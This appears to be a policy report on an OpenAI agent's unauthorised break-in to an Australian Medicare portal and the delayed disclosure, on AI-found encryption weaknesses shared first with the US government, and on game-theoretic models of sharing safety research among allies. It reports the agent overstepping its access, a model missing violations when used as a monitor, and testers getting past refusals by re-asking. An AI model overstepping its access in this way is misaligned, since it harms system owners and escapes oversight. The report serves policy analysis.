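| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 95 |
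| 24 September | The breach is public | 97 |

For about two-thirds of the delay before the email, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. The other 29 days are harder to excuse. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and send a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared early findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). An early warning is more likely to be wrong, but OpenAI waited four weeks and its five-paragraph email still left out the credentials.

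OpenAI also sent its notices to an inbox meant for members of the public to report security problems. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told Australian MPs that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to reach "the technical counterparties" (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). He accepted that it would have been better to go straight to government officials. Independent researchers use such inboxes to report vulnerabilities they have found in other people's software. In this case, OpenAI's own model had exploited the vulnerability, and an official skimming an email about a "security vulnerability" could easily have missed the difference.

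Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's Sam Altman in September while serving as acting prime minister. Altman apparently did not tell him about the breach, and it is unclear whether Altman knew of it at the time.

Australia also caused delays. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day, and it took twelve days to contact OpenAI, although the email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, found that official procedures worked well for malicious hacking but were not designed to recognise something this new. The review still judged both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate".

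It is not known whether OpenAI told any US agency before it wrote to Services Australia. An agency that knew could have warned Canberra through intelligence channels, though nothing would have obliged it to. OpenAI's delay was poor handling of an embarrassing discovery in either case, but if an agency knew, Washington also withheld a warning about an ally's own computers.

### Australia's response

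Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure. He said publicly that it had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). Within days, his government ordered departments to urgently review the security of their outdated computer systems (CNA, *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack*, 2026).

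In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local task force. It also tightened the network restrictions and monitoring on its research. OpenAI and Anthropic had declined to send executives to a Senate hearing on 1 October, citing short notice, and the Senate cancelled it. Kwon flew to Sydney for another hearing five days later, without Altman. He told MPs that OpenAI would now report such incidents immediately and step in at once if it found an agent capable of unauthorised actions.

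Australia had planned to manage AI mainly through existing laws, an approach set out in the Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe*, but on 10 November the government announced a dedicated AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could penalise companies that breach mandatory safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models, or fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. The government plans to legislate in 2027. Carly Kind, the privacy commissioner, thinks AI companies have largely ignored how far existing rules, including those on cybersecurity, apply to them.

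On the same day, the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. The one on reporting asks the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit, but the requirement would cover both cyber incidents caused by agents and misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The Medicare breach was an example of both. Parliament will still have to define "rapidly" in hours or days, and decide whether the time limit starts when the agent acts or when the company finds out.

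Another recommendation is a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it had developed did harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Hacking offences usually depend on intent, and OpenAI says the breach was unintentional. Several Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution anyway. Albanese did not answer directly when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said no company should be able to argue that it "didn't know the computer was loaded".

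Such an offence could make companies slower to report, since a prompt and frank report would give prosecutors evidence against them. Penalties for late notice encourage faster reporting, but they can be imposed only if the government eventually learns of the incident. Australia learned of this one because OpenAI told it, and a company that expected charges might have searched its old logs less thoroughly. Promising lighter treatment to companies that report quickly would help.

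The review also acknowledged Australia's weak position, finding that AI developers can see far more of their models' behaviour than any government can. It recommended encouraging developers to set up research and safety work in Australia, explicitly to gain leverage over them.

The Australian government was not especially open either. The tabled messages show that officials worried OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready. The government first published only the review's recommendations, and Albanese suggested it withheld the rest for national security reasons. It has since released the report.

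### Reporting duties that stop at the border

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to report serious incidents. California's law, SB 53, was in force in 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027.

California gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's law allows 72 hours. OpenAI had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, so a 15-day limit would have expired by 27 August and a 72-hour limit by 15 August. A warning at the 72-hour limit would have come 26 days before the actual email, but still eight weeks after the break-in.

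But the breach probably did not count as a critical safety incident under California's law. The law's definition covers theft or alteration of model weights and loss of control of a model, if either kills or injures someone. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than fifty deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars of damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes such a catastrophe more likely. An agent that reads files on a foreign health website fits none of these well.

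Even a reportable incident would not have led to a warning to Canberra. SB 53 lets California pass reports to its legislature, its governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. The New York and Illinois laws also direct reports to state authorities and do not appear to require a developer to warn another country. This is unsurprising, since state legislatures answer to their own residents and the US Constitution leaves foreign relations mostly to Washington. The EU's AI Act likewise directs reports of serious incidents to European authorities.

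A country that wants to be warned therefore needs a law of its own, as Australia has concluded. A large country, or a bloc like the EU, can enforce one by threatening a company's sales, but Kenya would find that harder. A developer might also have to meet dozens of different deadlines and definitions while its staff are still working out what happened. One shared rule requiring developers to promptly tell the owner of any system their model has entered would be simpler and would cover small countries too.

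### The Paris Call

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, the day before Australia announced its regulator. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing of models "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and a safety group complained that the text was too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

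The Paris Call would probably not have changed much in the Australian case. The best reason to think it might have is OpenAI's signature, because staying silent would have broken a public promise. But OpenAI did send an alert, late and to the wrong inbox, and a promise without a deadline does not rule that out. The company could also have argued that the incident was not serious, and Albanese called its direct effects minor. A promise about alerts would not have helped during the first 54 days either, because OpenAI had not looked and so had nothing to report.

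Such a commitment could still help if the signatories agreed on details, especially a named contact in each government who is available at any hour. That would have saved most of the nine days it took the news to get from a public inbox to the prime minister's office. It would help less when a government is the first to learn of an incident. The United States has not signed the Paris Call, so its agencies have made no promise under it to tell anyone.

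## Encryption weaknesses disclosed first to the United States

OpenAI took four weeks to tell Australia about a break-in it already knew of. OpenAI and Anthropic each found weaknesses in widely used encryption and say they reported them promptly, but to the US government, which then told Britain. Other allies may have learned of the weaknesses only on 2 December 2026, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) issued a public warning that named no algorithm.

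In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately, in recent months, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They did not make clear whether they had found the same weaknesses or different ones.

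### What a weakness in a cipher means

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects bank logins, phone calls and home Wi-Fi. It also helps keep hackers out of cars and power grids, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

A key is a very large number, and an attacker can always try every possible key. Designers therefore make keys long enough that this is impractical. A common length is 128 bits, which allows 2^128 different keys. A machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all.

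A weakness is a way to break the cipher in fewer steps than its designers expected, and its importance depends on how many fewer. If a shortcut cut the work by a factor of a thousand, a machine performing a trillion steps per second would still need ten million billion years. If it cut the work to 2^64 steps, the same machine could finish in about seven months, and a hundred such machines could finish in two days. Anthropic and OpenAI have not said where their findings fall in this range, only that there is no immediate threat to the public.

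Websites also rely on public-key encryption, which lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key. Software makers use it to sign updates so that a computer can check where an update came from. Public-key encryption depends on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the oldest systems, anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody has published a practical way to recover them from the product when they are large enough. A big enough quantum computer could recover them, so the American standards agency, NIST, has issued "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics.

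A software company can usually fix a bug with a patch, but when an encryption algorithm is flawed, the owners of every affected system have to replace it. Even that does not protect what they have already sent. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later, so an embassy that changes its encryption in 2028 cannot protect messages that someone recorded in 2026.

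Naming the algorithm would help attackers mainly by telling them where to look. Mathematicians have attacked the main ciphers for decades with little success, so a hostile intelligence service has no strong reason to use a year of computing power on any one of them. Knowing that a particular cipher had a shortcut would give it a reason. Two companies got results separately, so a third group with a strong model could probably do the same, and sooner if it had a hint.

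The same silence makes it hard for a defender to decide what to repair first. Suppose a defence ministry uses one algorithm to sign software updates and another to protect its cables. If the first is weak, the ministry should start there, because an attacker might one day pass off malicious software as genuine. If the second is weak, the cables are more urgent, because someone may already be storing them to decrypt later. Without knowing which algorithm is weak, the ministry has to guess or try to replace everything at once.

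### Anthropic's published work on post-quantum encryption

On 30 November, two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published a different finding about lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the new post-quantum systems. The company described a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer. The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser explains in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that the attack would take resources of "astronomical proportions" to threaten systems now in use.

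According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), Anthropic showed the lattice work to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing it. It was just as open about an earlier discovery. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026), published in July, describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature system, and on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. None of the attacks Anthropic has published poses a practical danger to systems in use, but the companies have claimed only that the withheld findings pose no immediate threat to the public.

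Many people confused the November papers with the secret findings. The NSA was urging everyone to move to post-quantum standards just after Anthropic had said that its lattice results lowered its long-term confidence in some of the mathematics involved, so the confusion could have led people to wrongly stay with the old encryption. The companies say the secret weaknesses do not affect the new standards, and the NSA has not changed its recommendation of the lattice-based ones.

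### The warning of 2 December

The NSA told the operators of America's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. They were also to remove several encryption methods that the government does not approve, including some that websites, software makers and cryptocurrencies commonly use. The NSA did not claim that anyone had broken these methods. It suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a stopgap for systems that operators cannot yet upgrade, so it presumably did not think the discoveries defeated RSA at that size.

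In a calmer statement the same day, the NSA, the cyber defence agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said that the discoveries did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". Eight American companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call to switch.

The two messages were compatible, but together they left even specialists unsure how worried to be. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which rumours spread that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a problem with large implications for encryption, and the price of Bitcoin plunged. By Saturday an American official was assuring reporters that people did not need to hoard food.

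Hints about the weaknesses soon appeared anyway. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, who runs the American internet company Cloudflare. Prince confirmed that his company had received a briefing and called the matter "a big deal". He could not yet give all the details, but his warning covered "anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography", which includes most of the older public-key encryption on the internet. The Financial Times, however, reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard that online finance uses. Both could be right, since a real weakness can fall well short of a break.

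### Which allies knew

Britain is the only ally that has publicly confirmed being told of the discovery privately. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on 3 December that the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, but did not say when (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned algorithms "currently in use", but he would not name them or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

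Whitehouse said that questions about who had made the discovery, and why its details were secret, were "for NSA". He would probably have needed American consent to say more. It is unclear whether British experts checked the mathematics themselves or relied on the NSA's judgement.

Canada, Australia and New Zealand are also in the Five Eyes pact, so the NSA could have told them by the same route. There is no public confirmation that it did.

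Less is known about whether the rest of Europe had notice. On 3 December, Germany's cybersecurity agency recommended a quick switch to quantum-safe encryption (FinanzNachrichten.de, *BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie*, 2026). It agreed with the Americans and the British that there was no immediate threat, according to Times of Suriname's *Europe calls to beef up cybersecurity against AI, quantum threats*. The American agencies had published the same assessment a day earlier, so the German agency's agreement does not show that the NSA had briefed it. Nothing public shows whether France or the EU's institutions had any notice, and Anthropic and OpenAI mentioned no government except the American one.

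The companies also said they had consulted the US government closely on "what to disclose and when". A French official who asked Anthropic for the algorithm's name would therefore probably have to persuade Washington too.

The Americans have a reasonable defence of their order of priority. A few American companies run much of the internet, and when Cloudflare or Apple changes its encryption, German and French users benefit without doing anything. Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 per cent of British internet traffic, and that people who use reputable services and automatic updates would get the remaining improvements. Briefing Cloudflare may well have protected more Germans than briefing the German government would have. But Cloudflare cannot upgrade the systems that allied armed forces, ministries and banks run themselves.

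Anthropic and OpenAI, which know most about the findings, are moving fastest. They had planned to switch their own systems to the new standards over several years but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. The National Cyber Security Centre has kept its existing timetable, under which British organisations should move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. An American executive order from June sets similar dates for important systems and gives agencies until 2035 to finish.

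Part of the difference is practical, since two young technology companies can replace their encryption much faster than a health service can. But an ally that has seen none of the details cannot tell how much of the companies' hurry comes from what they know. Whitehouse advised that the British deadlines "aren't optional", which is firmer than before but gives an organisation no reason to aim for 2027.

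### The NSA's request to pause

On 6 December Axios reported on the private talks behind the warning. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) summarises its account. In the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began talking to the NSA and CAISI, the US government's AI testing body. The companies reported that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

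This alarmed the NSA, and the administration asked the companies to pause the work. The New York Times had reported that the request came from the NSA, which also wanted to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. It is unclear whether every company complied. Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause in their joint statement. They defended testing their models' codebreaking ability before release, saying that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

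Axios also reported that the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays them. Jim VandeHei, the Axios co-founder who wrote the report, compared this to a secret regulatory regime and wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. The report relies on unnamed sources, and The Next Web, which published Constantin's summary, had not verified it.

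If the account is right, the NSA's hold begins earlier than the White House's reported control over who may use cyber models. Britain's testers might never see a model that the NSA had stopped early, or learn what it could do. The NSA, whose work includes breaking other countries' codes, would know what the model could do.

### The argument over secrecy

A researcher who finds a software flaw usually tells the maker, waits for a patch and then publishes. This works because the wait is typically weeks or months. Replacing a cipher across a country takes years, so publishing the details now would expose systems long before their owners could fix them. Whitehouse said he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which he thought would remain a matter for national security, but full publication could give them the means to do so.

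In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian describes the harm caused by this secrecy. By 4 December, NIST, which sets the civilian encryption standards, had published only one short statement, late on 3 December, which named no algorithms and gave no technical detail. Soghoian understands that the experts who know the details have promised secrecy and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke. Everyone else had to work from "breadcrumbs".

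He also notes that the most useful technical information came from the NSA, an agency that many cryptographers regard as a malicious actor. This is awkward for allies, who have to decide how quickly to replace their encryption on the word of a foreign codebreaking agency that will not give its reasons. In the NSA's favour, it issued a warning, and sooner than the companies expected, which it would not have done if it had wanted only to exploit the weakness.

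Goldwasser supports careful disclosure when a finding threatens systems in use and people need time to respond, but she opposes slowing the research itself. She argues that cryptography has become strong through decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in the field, but her argument does not depend on it.

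Other cryptographers had made a similar case before the secret findings became public. In July, Matthew Green argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, since the world was already choosing new standards and could still drop the weak ones (quoted in Willison, 2026). Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that large companies and independent experts now insist that controls on such research would harm national security.

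The best argument for a pause is that it would delay discoveries that could be stolen. Intelligence officials fear that China could take the companies' work and use it to break encryption. But a pause at two or three American companies would not bind a Chinese laboratory. If openly published models trail the best closed ones by only months in mathematics, as they do in hacking, a pause would not gain much time, and Britain's timetable for its most important systems runs for another four years.

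Keeping the algorithm's name secret is easier to justify than a pause, at least for a while, but the NSA could still give the name to allied cybersecurity agencies on condition that they use it only to set priorities. Each additional recipient increases the risk of a leak, but Washington accepted that risk with Cloudflare, and it is hard to argue that the German or French agency needs the name less than an American company does. Neither the NSA nor the companies have said when they will publish the name.

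## Whether withholding safety research raises risk

The NSA and the AI companies have kept the name of a weak cipher from most allies because attackers could use it too. Governments and companies must also decide whether to share all kinds of safety research, including test results, incident reports and methods of preventing harm. Critics of secrecy believe withholding this research from allies endangers everyone.

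### What each side claims

Critics of withholding safety research argue that an ally without it deploys AI less safely or defends itself less well against other people's AI. They say some of the resulting harm reaches other countries, possibly including the one that withheld the research.

Withholding even one test result could raise risk. For example, AISI found that GPT-6.2 Astra overlooks some safety violations when it reviews transcripts. A Portuguese ministry that wanted the model to supervise its other AI agents would need to know this. If AISI had withheld the result, the ministry might have learned of the problem from an accident.

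However, harm does not always cross borders. If a faulty model scrambles Portuguese tax records, the damage mostly stays in Portugal. But a break-in at a Portuguese bank could spread through the payment systems that connect it to other banks, and criminals who take over a hospital's computers can use them to attack targets in any country.

Defenders of secrecy answer that sharing can also raise risk. The research may leak to an attacker, help its readers build stronger models, or make them bold enough to use systems they would otherwise have left alone.

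No one can observe the same country in the same year both with and without the safety research, so much of the careful reasoning about whether withholding it raises risk uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

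Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1, and the team does not mind who wins when e is 0. The three authors then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

Suppose two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, and both choose safety level s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains d × s × e/μ. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it now runs an extra risk d of disaster, for an expected loss of d/2. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(2e). If μ and e are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time.

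If each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams take more precautions because they expect to win anyway. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the size of the lead matters. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.1 and chooses a safety level s, the probability of avoiding disaster. The trailing team can win only by choosing a safety level below s − 0.1. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s to it, where e measures the enmity between the teams, so it has no reason to cut safety to win as long as s is at most 0.1/e. A leader facing a bitter rival (e = 1) therefore chooses a safety level of only 0.1 and causes a disaster nine times in ten, while one facing a friend (e = 0.1) can take every precaution and still win.

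The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams when μ is 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (bitter rivals) | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.1 (close friends) | 0% | 39% | 10% |

Knowing more can make bitter rivals more dangerous, an effect Armstrong and colleagues call "the curse of too much information". In their model, if μ is 2, so that skill counts for more than risk-taking, such rivals cause a disaster 33 per cent of the time when each knows only its own capability and 42 per cent when both know everything. Between friends, open knowledge lowers the risk, from 39 per cent to 10 in the table. The risk is lowest when neither side knows any capability, even its own, but governments that can read published test scores can hardly be that ignorant.

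The 39 per cent figure looks implausible for teams that barely mind losing. It arises because even the smallest lead guarantees a win in this game, so even friendly teams have a reason to take slightly fewer precautions.

### When luck matters

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes that assumption for a race between two states, so that a lead improves a state's chance of winning but does not guarantee victory. The chance is 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)), where m measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.1 wins 62 per cent of the time when m is 5 and 99 per cent when m is 50.

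They found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners does more to improve a state's chance of winning. When capabilities are openly known, states that discover they are far apart feel less pressure to cut corners, while states that discover they are close cut corners to get ahead. In the case they plot, with enmity at 0.9, open knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is below about 6, and private knowledge is safer above that. At the crossing point, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time, so openness can become more dangerous even when a race is not very one-sided.

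Advocates of openness mainly cite the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles without showing them, and the US Air Force privately estimated in 1957 that the Soviet Union could have hundreds by 1959. The United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have slowed that race, although the public launch of Sputnik in 1957 sped up the space race.

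Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Each state bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit, so it takes fewer precautions. If winner and loser contribute equally to overall safety and neither knows its own capability, bitter rivals choose half the level of safety they otherwise would. Under the same formula, states with an enmity of 0.1 lower theirs by only 5 per cent. Allies who can harm each other by accident have much less reason to free-ride than rivals do.

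### How a safety advance can backfire

Neither of these games lets one side share safety research with the other. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) comes closer, because it examines what happens when a dangerous technology becomes safer for everyone.

In one model of a technology race, two states start with different levels of knowledge, and each may learn more in every round. A state can then wait, use a weaker version of the technology that it understands well, or use the strongest version it can build. Using the strongest version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also raises the chance of a disaster, which would hurt both states. A state that waits long enough learns to use the technology without risk, but the other state may win first.

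With enmity set at 0.3, the authors find that behaviour changes sharply with the risk of the strongest version. If that risk is below about 17 per cent, both states use their strongest version immediately. If it is above about 20 per cent, both wait, and they use the weaker version only if the lagging state catches up.

Suppose a safety advance cuts the risk of the strongest version from 22 per cent to 16. Solving the game with the paper's settings gives a total chance of disaster of about 17 per cent, up from about 4, because both states had been holding back and the advance removed their reason to. Even if the strongest version's risk fell to 6 per cent, the total would be about 6, still higher than when both states were afraid of it. This is risk compensation, the tendency to take more chances when each one seems safer.

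When states are more hostile to each other, a safety advance is more likely to reduce total risk. Hostile states are more willing to use their strongest AI systems anyway, so the advance has less caution to undo. This has an uncomfortable implication for sharing with allies, because a modest safety advance is most likely to embolden the friendliest and most cautious receivers, which also start from a low level of risk.

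Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety research until it makes a powerful technology much safer, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it. They do not conclude that safety research should stay secret. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* lets users explore a similar case, in which researchers find a cheap way to align many, but not all, AI systems and tell every company and government.

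### Whether allies behave like rivals

All three groups wrote mainly about competitors, and two of them use Britain and the United States as an example of low enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its rival had been Britain instead of Germany. Stafford and colleagues think Britain would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to catch up with a new American weapon.

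The history of nuclear weapons mostly supports the view that withholding research from allies does not cause a reckless race. The United States cut Britain off from nuclear cooperation in 1946, but the two countries did not race each other recklessly. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 led the United States to compete harder with the Soviet Union but share more nuclear information with Britain.

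Most allies do not build frontier models, so they are not in the race. They decide whether and when to use models built by others, and each government that deploys the same American model can have a separate accident. For these governments, a greater willingness to take risks matters more than fear of a rival's progress. A health ministry that reads a reassuring test report, for example, may extend an AI system to more hospitals even if nobody is competing with it.

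The knowledge in the first two games also differs from safety research. In those games, states learn how capable a rival is, while a safety report may combine a measure of capability with a warning and a method. If an ally learns that an American model can take over a weakly defended network, it knows both what to protect and how far ahead the Americans are.

Sharing may also reduce the number of competitors. In the game by Armstrong and colleagues, three bitter rivals who know nothing about capabilities cause a disaster 67 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for two. If two allies pooled their work, a three-way race that includes China would become a two-way race. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging projects for this reason, and they list sharing technology among the ways to reduce enmity. But much of today's race is between American companies, and denying AISI's staff access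 to a new model does not reduce competition between OpenAI and Anthropic.

A leading state can also ask for restraint in return for sharing. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, analyse a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, as long as both sides do better by keeping it. In 1949 the United States offered Britain ready-made bombs on similar terms, and Britain refused. Allied governments today might accept such a bargain more readily for AI, since few have a frontier programme to give up, but for the same reason the United States would gain less from it.

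### An illustrative calculation

A small example shows how the arguments combine. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose an ally has a 50 per cent chance of deploying an AI system that, if deployed, has a 10 per cent chance of causing a serious accident. The total risk is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 per cent. Another government then shares research that halves the risk of an accident after deployment to 5 per cent. Because the system now looks safer, the chance that the ally deploys it rises to 80 per cent, and the total risk becomes 0.8 × 0.05, or 4 per cent. Sharing the research has reduced the total risk, but if the chance of deployment had stayed at 50 per cent, the total would have fallen to 2.5 per cent.

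Sharing reduces the total risk unless it at least doubles the chance of deployment. For an ally that was already 50 per cent likely to deploy, sharing can at worst leave the risk unchanged, but it can increase the risk for a more cautious ally. If that ally's chance of deployment rose from 20 per cent to 60, the total risk would rise from 2 per cent to 3. The same effect appears in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, but here it occurs without a race.

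Shared research might also leak to an attacker. In the original example, sharing lowers risk by one percentage point. If an attacker could use the leaked research to raise risk by ten points, the gain from sharing disappears once a leak is 10 per cent likely. A government that thinks an ally's ministry is that likely to lose a document within a few years has reasonable grounds for withholding it, at least if the document would be that useful to an attacker.

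The two governments may also disagree about sharing because they count different harms, even if they agree on every probability. Suppose only a fifth of the damage from the ally's accident would reach the United States, while the attacker would strike only American targets. Sharing would then lower the risk to the United States by the equivalent of 0.2 percentage points, and a 2 per cent chance of a leak would cancel that reduction. For the ally, sharing would be worthwhile however likely a leak was.

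The example counts accidents but leaves out the benefits of using AI. An ally that deploys a safer system in more hospitals may save lives, so the calculation is somewhat biased towards secrecy.

### Which research gives capability away

The damage from a leak depends on what the research contains. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers the same four risks for each of four areas of work. Cooperation could make the most capable models stronger, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets, such as how a country protects its power grid, or let a partner do harm, for instance by planting a backdoor (a hidden way into a system).

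They judged that rivals can cooperate more easily on shared procedures and verification methods than on infrastructure and evaluations. The table separates some of the material within those areas, ordered roughly from least to most revealing.

| Research | Capability it gives away | Other dangers |
|---|---|---|
| Common definitions, incident formats and safety procedures | Almost none, because it records what all sides already know | A government may bend the standards to suit its own companies |
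| Ways to verify a claim, such as how much computing a developer used | Usually little | Inspectors may see how a data centre protects itself, and a partner may build in a backdoor |
| General testing software | Little | Some tools also speed up ordinary development |
| Tests for false or biased answers | Little | Few |
| Tests of hacking or weapons skills | Some, because a score gives a developer a target | The questions may reveal sensitive knowledge |
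| Shared computing power | Possibly a lot | A partner can use it for harmful projects |
| Techniques for drawing out a model's full ability | A lot, because they work on any similar model | A leak strengthens an attacker's model directly |

Safety research can be hard to separate from work that makes models more capable. Testers need techniques that draw out a model's abilities, because a dangerous model can score badly for lack of a good prompt. But researchers found that one such technique, telling a model to "think step by step," greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes it both safer and more useful.

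Some of the material allies have argued over does not fit this scheme well. A list of unpatched flaws, the details of a jailbreak or the name of a weak cipher does not make any model more capable, but an attacker could use it immediately. How many people see it and how soon someone fixes the problem matter more than the kind of research. Ding's study of nuclear safety devices adds another difficulty. Complex techniques pass between people who work together, so posting a document online may not teach a small country's new institute to test AI agents well.

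Two of the four questions have different answers for an ally. Washington has little reason to fear a British backdoor, and it should not mind much if British testers become more skilled. Shared research could still leak to someone else or make all models stronger. Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations hard for rivals to share, but allies should find them easier to share.

In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested a model's hacking skills together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and before the company published the model's weights. The speed suggests that allies can share sensitive testing work when both governments want to. But Kimi K3 was a Chinese model, so the main result did not require Washington to disclose anything about an unreleased American one.

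### How much time withholding buys

Withholding helps only until attackers can get the same thing elsewhere. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, is the best public measure of that delay for hacking. It compares open and closed models on 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could manage to ones that need ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task.

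On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it. The gap was wider on AISI's simulated networks. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the strongest model of its time. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

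The estimated lag of four to seven months may be slightly too long, because AISI did not tune its tests to get the most out of the open models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a separate index by the research group Epoch AI and put a later model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

Attacking with open models is also cheap. One full attempt at AISI's simulated company network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model sometimes refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

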